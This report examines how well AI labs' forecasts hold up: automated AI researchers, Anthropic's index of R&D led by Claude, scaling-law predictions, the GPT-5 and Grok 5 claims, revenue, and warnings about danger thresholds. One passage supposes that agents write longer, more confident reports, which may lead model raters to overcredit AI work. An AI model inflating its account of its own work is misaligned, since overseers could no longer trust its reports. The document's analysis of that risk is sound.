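| Copies that work separately or as a team (essays only) | Researchers at OpenAI increasingly run several agents at once | Met on a small scale |

A system can get some human help and still meet Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, which allows it to ask for clarification "much like a highly capable employee would". OpenAI's interventions would fit that definition if researchers were answering sensible questions, but not if they were correcting agents that had gone wrong. OpenAI's published figure combines both kinds of intervention.

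The requirement for ability across most disciplines is the hardest to meet, and nobody has said which tests would show that a system meets it. Unless one does within about three months, the forecast on Anthropic's web page will be wrong. The forecast in the submission can't be judged until the end of 2027. If no such system exists by then, that forecast will have been a poor guide but not strictly false, because it said only "could".

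### Anthropic's index and the pace of progress

In September 2026 Anthropic published more useful evidence, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which may therefore overstate Claude's role.

The low February figure is some evidence against this worry. If the raters had been wrongly crediting Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the index could not have been below 1% in February. A constant error can therefore explain at most about one percentage point of the August figure. An error that grew between the two dates could explain more. For example, an agent in August might have written longer and more confident reports of its work, and a model reading them might have taken a good report as evidence that the agent had led the work. Human raters could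 test this by grading a random sample from both months without knowing which month each item came from.

The index doesn't measure speed. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development. There is no contradiction between the two findings. Suppose that the 26% of work led by Claude used to take 26% of the time, and that it now takes no time at all. By Amdahl's law, the total speed-up is

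$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

Even in this extreme case, everything gets done only 35% faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to halve the total time. The gain could be larger if AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, and smaller if Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

OpenAI wrote that, for the same reason, the overall pace of its progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures such as the number of experiments. Both labs have reported a steep rise in what AI does for their researchers, but neither presents this as an equally steep rise in research progress.

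### A test outside the labs

Doug Downey, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who has no connection with OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that coding agents were driving much of the interest in automated science. He thought the question was whether AI could do similar things beyond coding.

Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

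Unpublished questions are a good test because a model can't have memorised the answers, and the original authors know what a worthwhile result would look like. But they may judge an approach harshly if it differs from their own. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, because an agent that succeeds half the time would fail both in a quarter of such tests.

The result is broadly consistent with OpenAI's claim that its AI intern could do well-defined tasks with a person in charge, since the agents did manage the engineering. They failed to turn an open question into research that experts would accept, but OpenAI has promised that ability only for 2028.

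### The forecasts still open

The dates below are the latest ones at which a grader should reach a verdict.

| Forecast | Judge by | Confidence expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI emerges (Anthropic's web page) | End of March 2027 | "we expect" |
| AI builds its own successor with no human involvement (Clark) | End of 2027 | 30% |
| Powerful AI arrives within one to two years (Amodei) | January 2028 | "a decent chance" |
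| The current generation of AI autonomously builds the next (Amodei) | January 2028 | "may" |
| An automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | None: a goal |
| AI builds its own successor with no human involvement (Clark) | End of 2028 | About 60% |
| Powerful AI is built (Anthropic's submission) | 20 January 2029 | "will" |

Only Jack Clark gave probabilities. Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, made his forecast in May 2026. His two numbers also imply a third. If AI hasn't built its own successor by the end of 2027, he should think there is a (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 43% chance of its doing so in 2028. His Brier scores will depend on the date:

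| When it happens | Penalty for the 30% | Penalty for the 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| During 2028 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Later or never | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

A forecast of 50% on both questions would score 0.25 whatever happened. Clark's forecast would do worse than that only if the event came early, so it is more cautious than it first sounds. Because both questions are about the same event, a grader shouldn't count them as two independent successes or failures.

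OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by 2028 needs a fixed definition more urgently than its intern goal did. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would build the researcher "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quoted a description of it as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". By March 2026, The Decoder was describing it as a group of agents that would tackle problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. In September, OpenAI described a researcher that would work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment.

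The September version is narrower, though the supervision isn't entirely new, since Pachocki had said in March that people should stay in charge and set the goals. A grader should hold OpenAI to the October 2025 description of a system that completes larger projects autonomously. The system could still meet that description if people approved the topic, but not if they frequently corrected its work along the way.

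OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. It has said that it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, and in the summer of 2026 it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, its reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing power on models of Astra's class. Use on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only around 2%, so the restriction mostly shifted research to other models. A longer pause across all models could delay the automated researcher by much more. As with the Superalignment goal, a deliberate miss would be weak evidence about the researchers' technical judgment.

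### What an outside judge would need

An outside judge would need access to the requests that OpenAI's researchers actually make, and permission to draw a random sample before anyone knows how the agents did, but wouldn't need to publish OpenAI's research secrets. The sample should include failures, abandoned attempts and tasks with unclear outcomes. People who haven't seen the agent's work should estimate how long each task would take a skilled researcher, because a task looks easier once someone has solved it.

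For each task, the judge would record every human intervention and its purpose. Answering a question is normal supervision. Correcting a mistake shows the agent couldn't have finished alone, and supplying the central idea means the human did the research. Experts should then decide whether the result is good enough to use, without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work.

The test could be small. If an agent succeeded on 24 of 30 randomly chosen tasks lasting several days, its true success rate would probably lie between about 63% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish an intern that usually succeeds from one that usually fails, but too wide to show whether a new model is slightly better than the last one. The lab and the judge would have to agree on the pass mark before the first task.

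Staff opinion can help if the lab collects it in a form it can check later. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have included surveys that asked employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher within months. These are short-range forecasts by people with excellent access. Anthropic could score them by asking each person for a probability and checking the outcome afterward. It would also have to define "replace", since employees who use the same model every day may disagree about whether it already has.

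Judging the pace of research, rather than an agent's ability, requires a comparison. A lab could randomly assign well-matched projects to teams with either the newest agents or last year's, then compare how long each team takes to produce a result that the company adopts. This would somewhat slow the projects that use older agents. OpenAI says it wants the law to require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Such a requirement would be more useful if it covered this comparison as well as the counts of code, experiments and agent hours.

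## How large the next advance would be

Labs forecast the size of their next advance in two ways. Before a large training run finishes, engineers can use the results of much smaller runs to calculate how well the new model should do. Executives tell investors and interviewers that the next model will be ten times as capable, or a big leap forward. The engineers' forecasts specify a measure and a number, so anyone who has the results can score them, but most of the executives' forecasts include neither.

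### Extending a curve from small models

Most calculated forecasts are of loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the log score, usually with natural logarithms, of the model's predictions of the next word or word fragment across a large sample of text.

To forecast the loss of a large model, engineers:

1. train several small models by the method they plan to use for the large one, each with a different amount of compute
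2. measure every model's loss on the same text, which none of them saw in training
3. fit a curve to the results
4. read off the loss at the large model's compute, and write it down before the result is known.

The usual curve is a power law with an added constant:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *C* is compute and *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict the name a novelist will give the next character.

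Suppose three small models use a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the large run's compute, and their losses are 2.60, 2.28 and 2.024. The loss fell by 0.32 and then by 0.256, so each tenfold increase in compute brings 80% of the previous improvement. If improvements keep shrinking at this rate, they add up to 0.32 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.6, which puts the constant at 2.60 − 1.6 = 1.0. The third model's loss is 1.024 above the constant. Four more tenfold increases reduce that gap to 1.024 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.42, so the forecast loss for the large model is 1.42. A power law without the constant, fitted to the last two models, would forecast about 1.26, which is too optimistic.

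The method works only if the large model behaves like a bigger version of the small ones. If engineers change the data or set up the large run badly, the curve no longer applies.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known public example of such a prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a formula relating loss to training compute, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results, it predicted the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate and showed the match on a graph, but gave no figure for the error.

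Loss means little to someone who wants to use a model. OpenAI therefore also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where α and *k* are positive constants. Taking the logarithm helps because a smooth trend can look like a sudden jump when people plot raw pass rates. If the left-hand side is 3 for a small model and falls by 40% with each tenfold increase in compute, the typical pass rate goes from 5% to 17%, 34% and 52%. Someone who saw only the 5% might expect little from the large model.

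OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

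The prediction was impressively close for a trend extended a thousandfold, but the test left out the cases that matter most for safety. OpenAI could estimate pass rates only for problems that its small models solved at least once in many attempts, so the method can't forecast when a model will first do something that no smaller model can do.

OpenAI also published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it registered others that failed. It said it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before training future large models. Publishing those predictions when they are registered, even in encrypted form, would remove that doubt.

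On one task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the earlier curve would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail. In this task, a model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking. A 90% chance of winning $50 against a 10% chance of losing $10 is a good bet, even if the player then loses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the worked examples the model sees first, good bets won and bad bets lost. A model can easily learn from these to judge bets by their outcomes.

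### Why loss doesn't settle which skills appear

Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and a useful skill may affect very little of it. If one word in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of arithmetic, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90% where the old one gave 10%, the average loss falls by ln(9) / 10,000, or about 0.0002. Nobody would notice that drop on a loss curve, even though the model has gone from nearly always failing at the arithmetic to nearly always succeeding.

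On long tasks, a modest improvement in accuracy at each step can greatly raise the chance of success. If a job has 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time.

Multiple-choice test scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models put on the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For example, the probability of the right answer might rise from 35% to 40% while that of one wrong answer rises from 30% to 45%. The model's loss on the right answer falls, but the model now picks the wrong one. To forecast the test score, researchers have to predict how the probability of every option changes.

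### How well the calculations work now

The most direct check on this kind of forecasting is discouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on whether loss in small models predicts task performance in larger ones. After a mathematical transformation, the scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. A more flexible curve might fit some of the other 61%, but a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the large model's score.

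*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later task scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual pieces of text. The network learned from the training histories of openly available models. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families it hadn't learned from.

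The network's task is easier than OpenAI's was, which may explain why its average error of two points is smaller than OpenAI's problem would suggest. The network is given part of a model's own record before predicting the rest, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without any partial results. An average over 66 tasks can also include a few large errors, and those may matter most for safety.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on learning from small models, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that models with the same perplexity (another way of expressing loss) tend to have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. Testing one model at a given loss therefore gives a good idea of what others will be able to do when they reach it. This helps a company that is catching up much more than a lab at the frontier, which is training a model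 to a loss that no earlier model has reached.

Labs now also get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, and forecasting its effects is a newer problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study carried out partly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The researchers spent 100,000 of those hours training a model with 8 billion parameters using their preferred recipe, and its performance closely followed a curve they had extrapolated from results with less training.

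They also found that recipes differ in the highest performance they can reach, while many technical details mainly affect how quickly a model gets there. This makes short trials risky. If one recipe scores 50% early on but can never exceed 55%, and another scores 45% but could eventually reach 65%, a lab that compares only the early scores will choose the first and be disappointed by the large run.

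Predictions based on model size can also mislead. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on mathematical reasoning, with three repeats of each setup. The researchers used the models with up to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently the largest would learn. Bigger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off as size increased. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because a smaller model can take more training steps. The largest model was only 2.25 times the size of the next, so this was a much smaller extrapolation than OpenAI's.

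Judging by the public evidence, labs can forecast loss well when the training recipe stays the same. They forecast particular skills much less reliably, though their executives' announcements are nearly always about skills. Labs may have better forecasting methods that they don't publish.

### GPT-5 and the size of a step

Sam Altman made an unusually specific prediction about GPT-5 in March 2024, when he said he expected "the delta between 5 and 4" to be the same as the one between 4 and 3 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*; Fortune, 2024). He said he didn't know when GPT-5 would be released, and it came out 17 months later. He was vaguer at the Aspen Ideas Festival, where he said "We don't know yet" but still expected a "significant leap forward" (The Decoder, *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"*).

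Shortly before GPT-5 launched, people who had seen OpenAI's internal tests told The Information that the step up from GPT-4 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*. Altman told a podcast that he had felt "useless compared to the AI" when GPT-5 answered an emailed question that he couldn't, NDTV reported. One good answer is little evidence of a model's average performance. His remark was also hardly a forecast, since he already had the model. Anthropic's description of its Mythos model as "a step change" in March 2026 was hardly a forecast either, since customers were already testing it (Fortune, 2026).

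GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Five days later, Smith (2025) published *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*, a guide for disappointed users. Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). But much of the anger was about the model's colder personality, so it isn't evidence about how capable GPT-5 was. OpenAI responded to those complaints by bringing back the older GPT-4o.

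Test scores give a better comparison, though the answer depends on how people read them:

| Measure | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44% to 86% | A few points more |
| HumanEval, problems solved | 0% to 67% | 67% to 93.4% |
| HumanEval, problems failed | Cut to a third | Cut to a fifth |
| METR's time horizon | 36 times as long | 25 times as long |

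A writer for New Scientist used MMLU and HumanEval scores to argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step to GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that a model already close to the maximum score has little room to improve. On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4 had but eliminated a larger share of the remaining failures, which supports this reply.

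The time horizon suits Altman's forecast better because it has no maximum score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it as the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the two gains in the table and found both consistent with the longer-term trend. The earlier gain was 36-fold, or 5.2 doublings, and GPT-5's was 25-fold, or 4.6. Measured in doublings, GPT-5's gain was therefore about 90% of what Altman forecast. It took 29 months instead of 33, and in both periods the horizon doubled slightly faster than every six and a half months.

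METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, a 61-fold gain. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The 36-fold gain comes from the older tasks, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the revision makes it harder to claim that GPT-5 was a small step.

The forecast should therefore count as right about the time horizon, within a generous margin for error, and wrong about what most users noticed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reached a similar conclusion in *GPT-5*, calling the model an incremental step on benchmarks but "very on-trend".

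OpenAI also controlled the outcome, because it decides which model to call GPT-5. Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered the name for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but found none of them good enough. A company that gives no date can make almost any forecast about a future model come true by waiting for a big enough improvement before using the name. The name had also stopped indicating the scale of training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

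### Comparing promised and measured steps

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index helps explain why the large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 felt small. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, o1 at 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 at 150. About two-thirds of the total gain, 16.5 of 24.2 points, had already come with o1. GPT-5 would therefore have seemed a much smaller step to someone who had been using o1 or its successor, o3, than to someone who went straight from GPT-4.

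Altman had hinted at this in the 2024 interview, when he told Fridman that OpenAI didn't want to give the world "shock updates" and that perhaps it should release GPT-5 differently. He also expected "a new paradigm" for models that think longer about harder problems, and o1 fit that description. The forecast was good, but Altman had a large advantage because OpenAI had been working on the technique since at least November 2023.

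The index has several limits as a test of what labs promise:

- Its scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 isn't 19% better than 125.8, and no score is "ten times" another.
- It covers only what benchmarks measure, which leaves out price, personality and much of what makes a model useful at work.
- Its scores are estimates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap of two or three points between models may mean nothing.
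- Testing Altman's forecast on the index would require a dependable score for GPT-3. As Epoch AI points out, newer models have nearly maxed out most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 achieved a meaningful score.

The index can still show the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A month earlier, Altman had forecast that the next step would be as large as the last. That would have looked ambitious to anyone who expected progress to slow down, but the acceleration made it more likely to come true.

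### Anthropic's model "10 times more capable"

A year before Altman's interview, Anthropic had promised investors a larger step. Its slides, obtained by TechCrunch, described a "frontier model", tentatively named Claude-Next, that would be 10 times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) reported on 7 April that Anthropic planned to build the model over the next 18 months, or by October 2024.

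That deadline may be a misreading. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch as saying the model would "require a billion dollars in spending over the next 18 months". Anthropic might have meant to spend the money by October 2024 and finish the model later. A grader would need to see the slides to tell which reading is correct.

A bigger problem is that "10 times more capable" has no unit. If it means a time horizon ten times as long, and the horizon had grown steadily between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gain would have taken about 21 months on METR's older tasks and about 16 on the newer ones. Whether the prediction met its 18-month deadline would then depend on which version of the tasks a grader used. But growth wasn't steady. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, so the horizon probably grew less in the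 18 months after the pitch than the average rate implies. By this measure Anthropic was somewhat too optimistic, though nobody had agreed to use it in 2023.

Only the compute estimate had a unit. Anthropic expected the model to need about 10²⁵ operations, which TechCrunch described as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models of the time used. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's training compute from its technical report a few weeks earlier, so no official figure for the leading model supported that comparison.

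Anthropic also predicted in its pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up in later cycles. This forecast may have mattered more to investors than the tenfold claim, because it implied that they had to invest soon. It can't be scored until those later generations of models exist, and a grader would then have to decide how far behind a competitor must be to count as unable to catch up.

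### Grok 5 and the 10% chance of AGI

Elon Musk has attached a probability to his company's next big advance, which makes him more useful to a grader than most executives. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His forecasts about Grok 5, a planned model from xAI, look like this as of mid-September 2026:

| Date | Musk's statement | Verdict |
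|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 5 will be out before the end of the year | Miss, at least eight months late |
| September 2025 | xAI "has a chance of reaching AGI" with it | Too vague to score |
| October 2025 | The probability of AGI is "now at 10% and rising" | Open |
| Late 2025 | xAI is aiming for a release in the first quarter of 2026 | Missed goal, at least five months late |
| January 2026 | It "might end up being nearly perfect" on a hard exam for AI | Too vague to score |
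| September 2026 | Asked how close Grok 4.8 is to AGI, he says it will be Grok 5 | Open |

In a September 2025 post, Elon Musk said he thought Grok 5 might reach AGI and that he had never thought this before, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI*. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large it Could Redefine Who* reported the two release dates and the 10% estimate. The exam was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and the model was still in training at the time, according to LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026*. In his latest remarks, Musk said that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything and reach AGI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

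If xAI releases Grok 5 and it isn't AGI, Musk's 10% forecast would do well on any proper scoring rule, although people will probably mock it. Its Brier penalty would be 0.01 and its log penalty 0.15 bits. A sceptic who had said 1% would score only 0.14 bits better, meaning the outcome was 1.1 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under Musk's. That is almost no reason to prefer one forecaster to the other. If Grok 5 is AGI, their scores would differ much more, with log penalties of 3.3 bits for Musk and 6.6 for the sceptic.

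Musk took a bigger risk in September 2026 when he replied that "it will be Grok 5." He gave no number, but this sounds much more confident than 10%. If a grader reads it as 90% and Grok 5 fails, his Brier penalty will be 0.81. The two statements need separate entries. Otherwise, Musk could cite the cautious one if Grok 5 disappoints and the confident one if it succeeds.

He defined AGI as capable of "doing anything a human with a computer can do". He thought AI that could outdo all of humanity and its machines was three to five years away. The AGI definition is demanding, since Grok 5 would fail to meet it if there were one important task it couldn't do. As with GPT-5, the company also chooses the name, so if a model disappoints in testing, xAI can call it Grok 4.9 and leave the forecast about Grok 5 open.

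The two missed release dates are better evidence about Musk's forecasting than the AGI estimate is, because they were short-term predictions about his own company's schedule, which he knew more about than anyone outside it.

### When labs expected too little

Labs have sometimes underestimated how successful their systems would be. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* that its success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. They knew what the model could do but not how much the public would want it, and a benchmark score would have been little help in forecasting that demand. Altman later told Fridman that ChatGPT had made much of the world start believing in AI, and that this had more to do with the interface and the training that made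 it helpful than with the underlying model.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with far more data. According to Dario Amodei, the company had planned its computing capacity for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 both grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold. The French technology site Clubic reported his account that May.

Annualizing a single quarter's growth magnifies the gap between actual demand and Anthropic's plan. Growth of 80 times a year is a factor of 80^(1/4), or about 3.0, each quarter, while the planned growth of ten times a year is a factor of about 1.8. After three months, demand was therefore about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. That is still a serious shortfall for a company that needs many months to obtain new data centres.

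A capacity plan isn't the same as a forecast, however. If a company loses *u* in profit for each unit of capacity it lacks, and pays *o* for each unit that sits idle, it should build enough to meet demand with probability

$$q = \frac{u}{u + o}$$

If idle capacity costs a company three times as much as a shortage, it should build only enough for the lowest quarter of the outcomes it considers possible. It will then run short three times out of four, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Anthropic's plan therefore shows that the company was unwilling to pay for enough capacity to serve 80-fold growth, but not how likely it thought such growth was. Amodei's statement that the growth had surprised the company is better evidence of a forecasting error.

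Anthropic then quickly bought more capacity. Its next funding announcement, published by the investor GIC, lists agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts and with Google and Broadcom for another five, as well as access to SpaceX's processors.

The tenfold plan looks more accurate over a longer period. Sacra, a company that analyses private firms, estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026, about ninefold in ten months. Anthropic's filing for its share offering shows that growth had slowed by then, with revenue rising 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. If revenue is a fair guide to usage, Anthropic was roughly right about the year's growth but badly wrong about how early it would come.

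Anthropic's revenue target for 2026 was much too low. In late 2025 the company was aiming for annualized revenue of $20–26 billion in 2026, according to a news report reposted by Longterm Wiki. Sacra's October estimate is three to four times that. Anthropic had also projected revenue of up to $70 billion for 2028, which The Decoder called an audacious leap. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year.

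Companies have a reason to give investors revenue targets they can beat, so the low target may not have been Anthropic's real median forecast either. But in 2023 Anthropic had told investors that its next model would be ten times as capable as any other. They could not check that claim as readily as a revenue target, which they can compare with the company's accounts within a year.

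## Warnings that the next model would reach a danger level

A warning about danger is harder to check than a revenue target. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their warnings more precise by publishing risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards. Since early 2025, both companies have warned that upcoming models might cross a threshold, and in the cases below the stronger safeguards followed within about three months. This record looks much better than the labs' record of predictions about code or release dates.

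OpenAI defines its danger levels in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model at the High level in biology could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can either write working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins.

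OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level in cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to High is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card*, the company warned that it might soon need these safeguards.

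| Warning | Wording | Declaration | Gap | What the lab had established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards" | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 months | Not yet whether the model needed them |
| OpenAI, 18 June 2025 | "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology" | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days | No "definitive evidence" of High |
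| OpenAI, November 2025 | Models will "cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future" | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2 to 3 months | No "definitive evidence" of High |
| OpenAI, 10 December 2025 | Planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 57 days | No "definitive evidence" of High |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | 25 days | The model meets the Critical threshold |

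### Which of the warnings were forecasts

The biology warning is the clearest forecast in the table because "we expect" implies a probability above 50%, OpenAI had defined the level, and its o3 model was still below it. "Upcoming" sets no deadline, but it clearly covers a model released 29 days after the warning.

The November warning, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, is also a forecast, although "the near future" sets no deadline. OpenAI judged that its next coding model also fell short of High, and the *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* repeats the forecast word for word. If GPT-5.3-Codex had fallen short too, OpenAI could have repeated the forecast again without being clearly wrong.

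OpenAI's December statement was weaker than the press coverage suggested. The company expected its models to keep improving at hacking contests and was planning as though each new one could reach High. A careful company also plans for things it thinks unlikely, so the statement did not support the word "likely" in Axios' headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

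Anthropic's warning has two hedges, "substantial probability" and "may", so a reader could take it to mean anything from 20% to 70%. OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra described the results so far from several days of testing, so it isn't a forecast. "Cannot rule out" is also close to a phrase that Teigen's review lists as too indeterminate to be useful. OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary" eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

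### Treating a model as dangerous without finding that it is

Astra is the only model in the table whose developer said it had actually crossed the threshold. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had "decided to treat" the product as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the same point when the product launched (Fortune, 2025).

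OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* uses almost the same words about hacking. Sam Altman was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). The system card is the better source for a grader because it describes the evidence as well as the label.

In June 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models would reach the High capability level in biology. A month later, it decided to act as if one had. Several models later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* still described the company as "treating" a new release as High. The forecast was correct if adopting safeguards counts as reaching the level, but the capability itself remains unconfirmed.

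Anthropic's case is even less informative. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to protect its next most advanced model in advance, even if it hadn't yet determined that the protections were necessary. That decision made the activation of ASL-3 almost certain, whatever the new model could do.

When Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic was still studying whether it needed ASL-3 safeguards and said it might go back to weaker ones. The warning had some basis in the model's abilities, since Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests and some outside testers found it "qualitatively" different from any model they had tried. But the warning was about "our next model", and Anthropic released two. The other, Claude Sonnet 4, improved more modestly and did not approach the ASL-3 threshold.

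There are good reasons to act before the evidence is complete. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. But the same policy makes a warning more likely to look correct. Let *c* be the chance that a model really crosses a threshold, and let *u* be the chance that the lab can't rule this out for a model that hasn't. If the lab adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a crossing, then

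$$P(\text{safeguards}) = c + (1-c)u$$

If 20% of new models cross the threshold and the lab can show that only half of the others are below it, the lab will add safeguards to 60% of its models, but only a third of those will have crossed. A lab that gave each new model a 60% chance of reaching the threshold would look well calibrated if judged by its own announcements, but it would have overstated that chance threefold.

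### What the labs already knew

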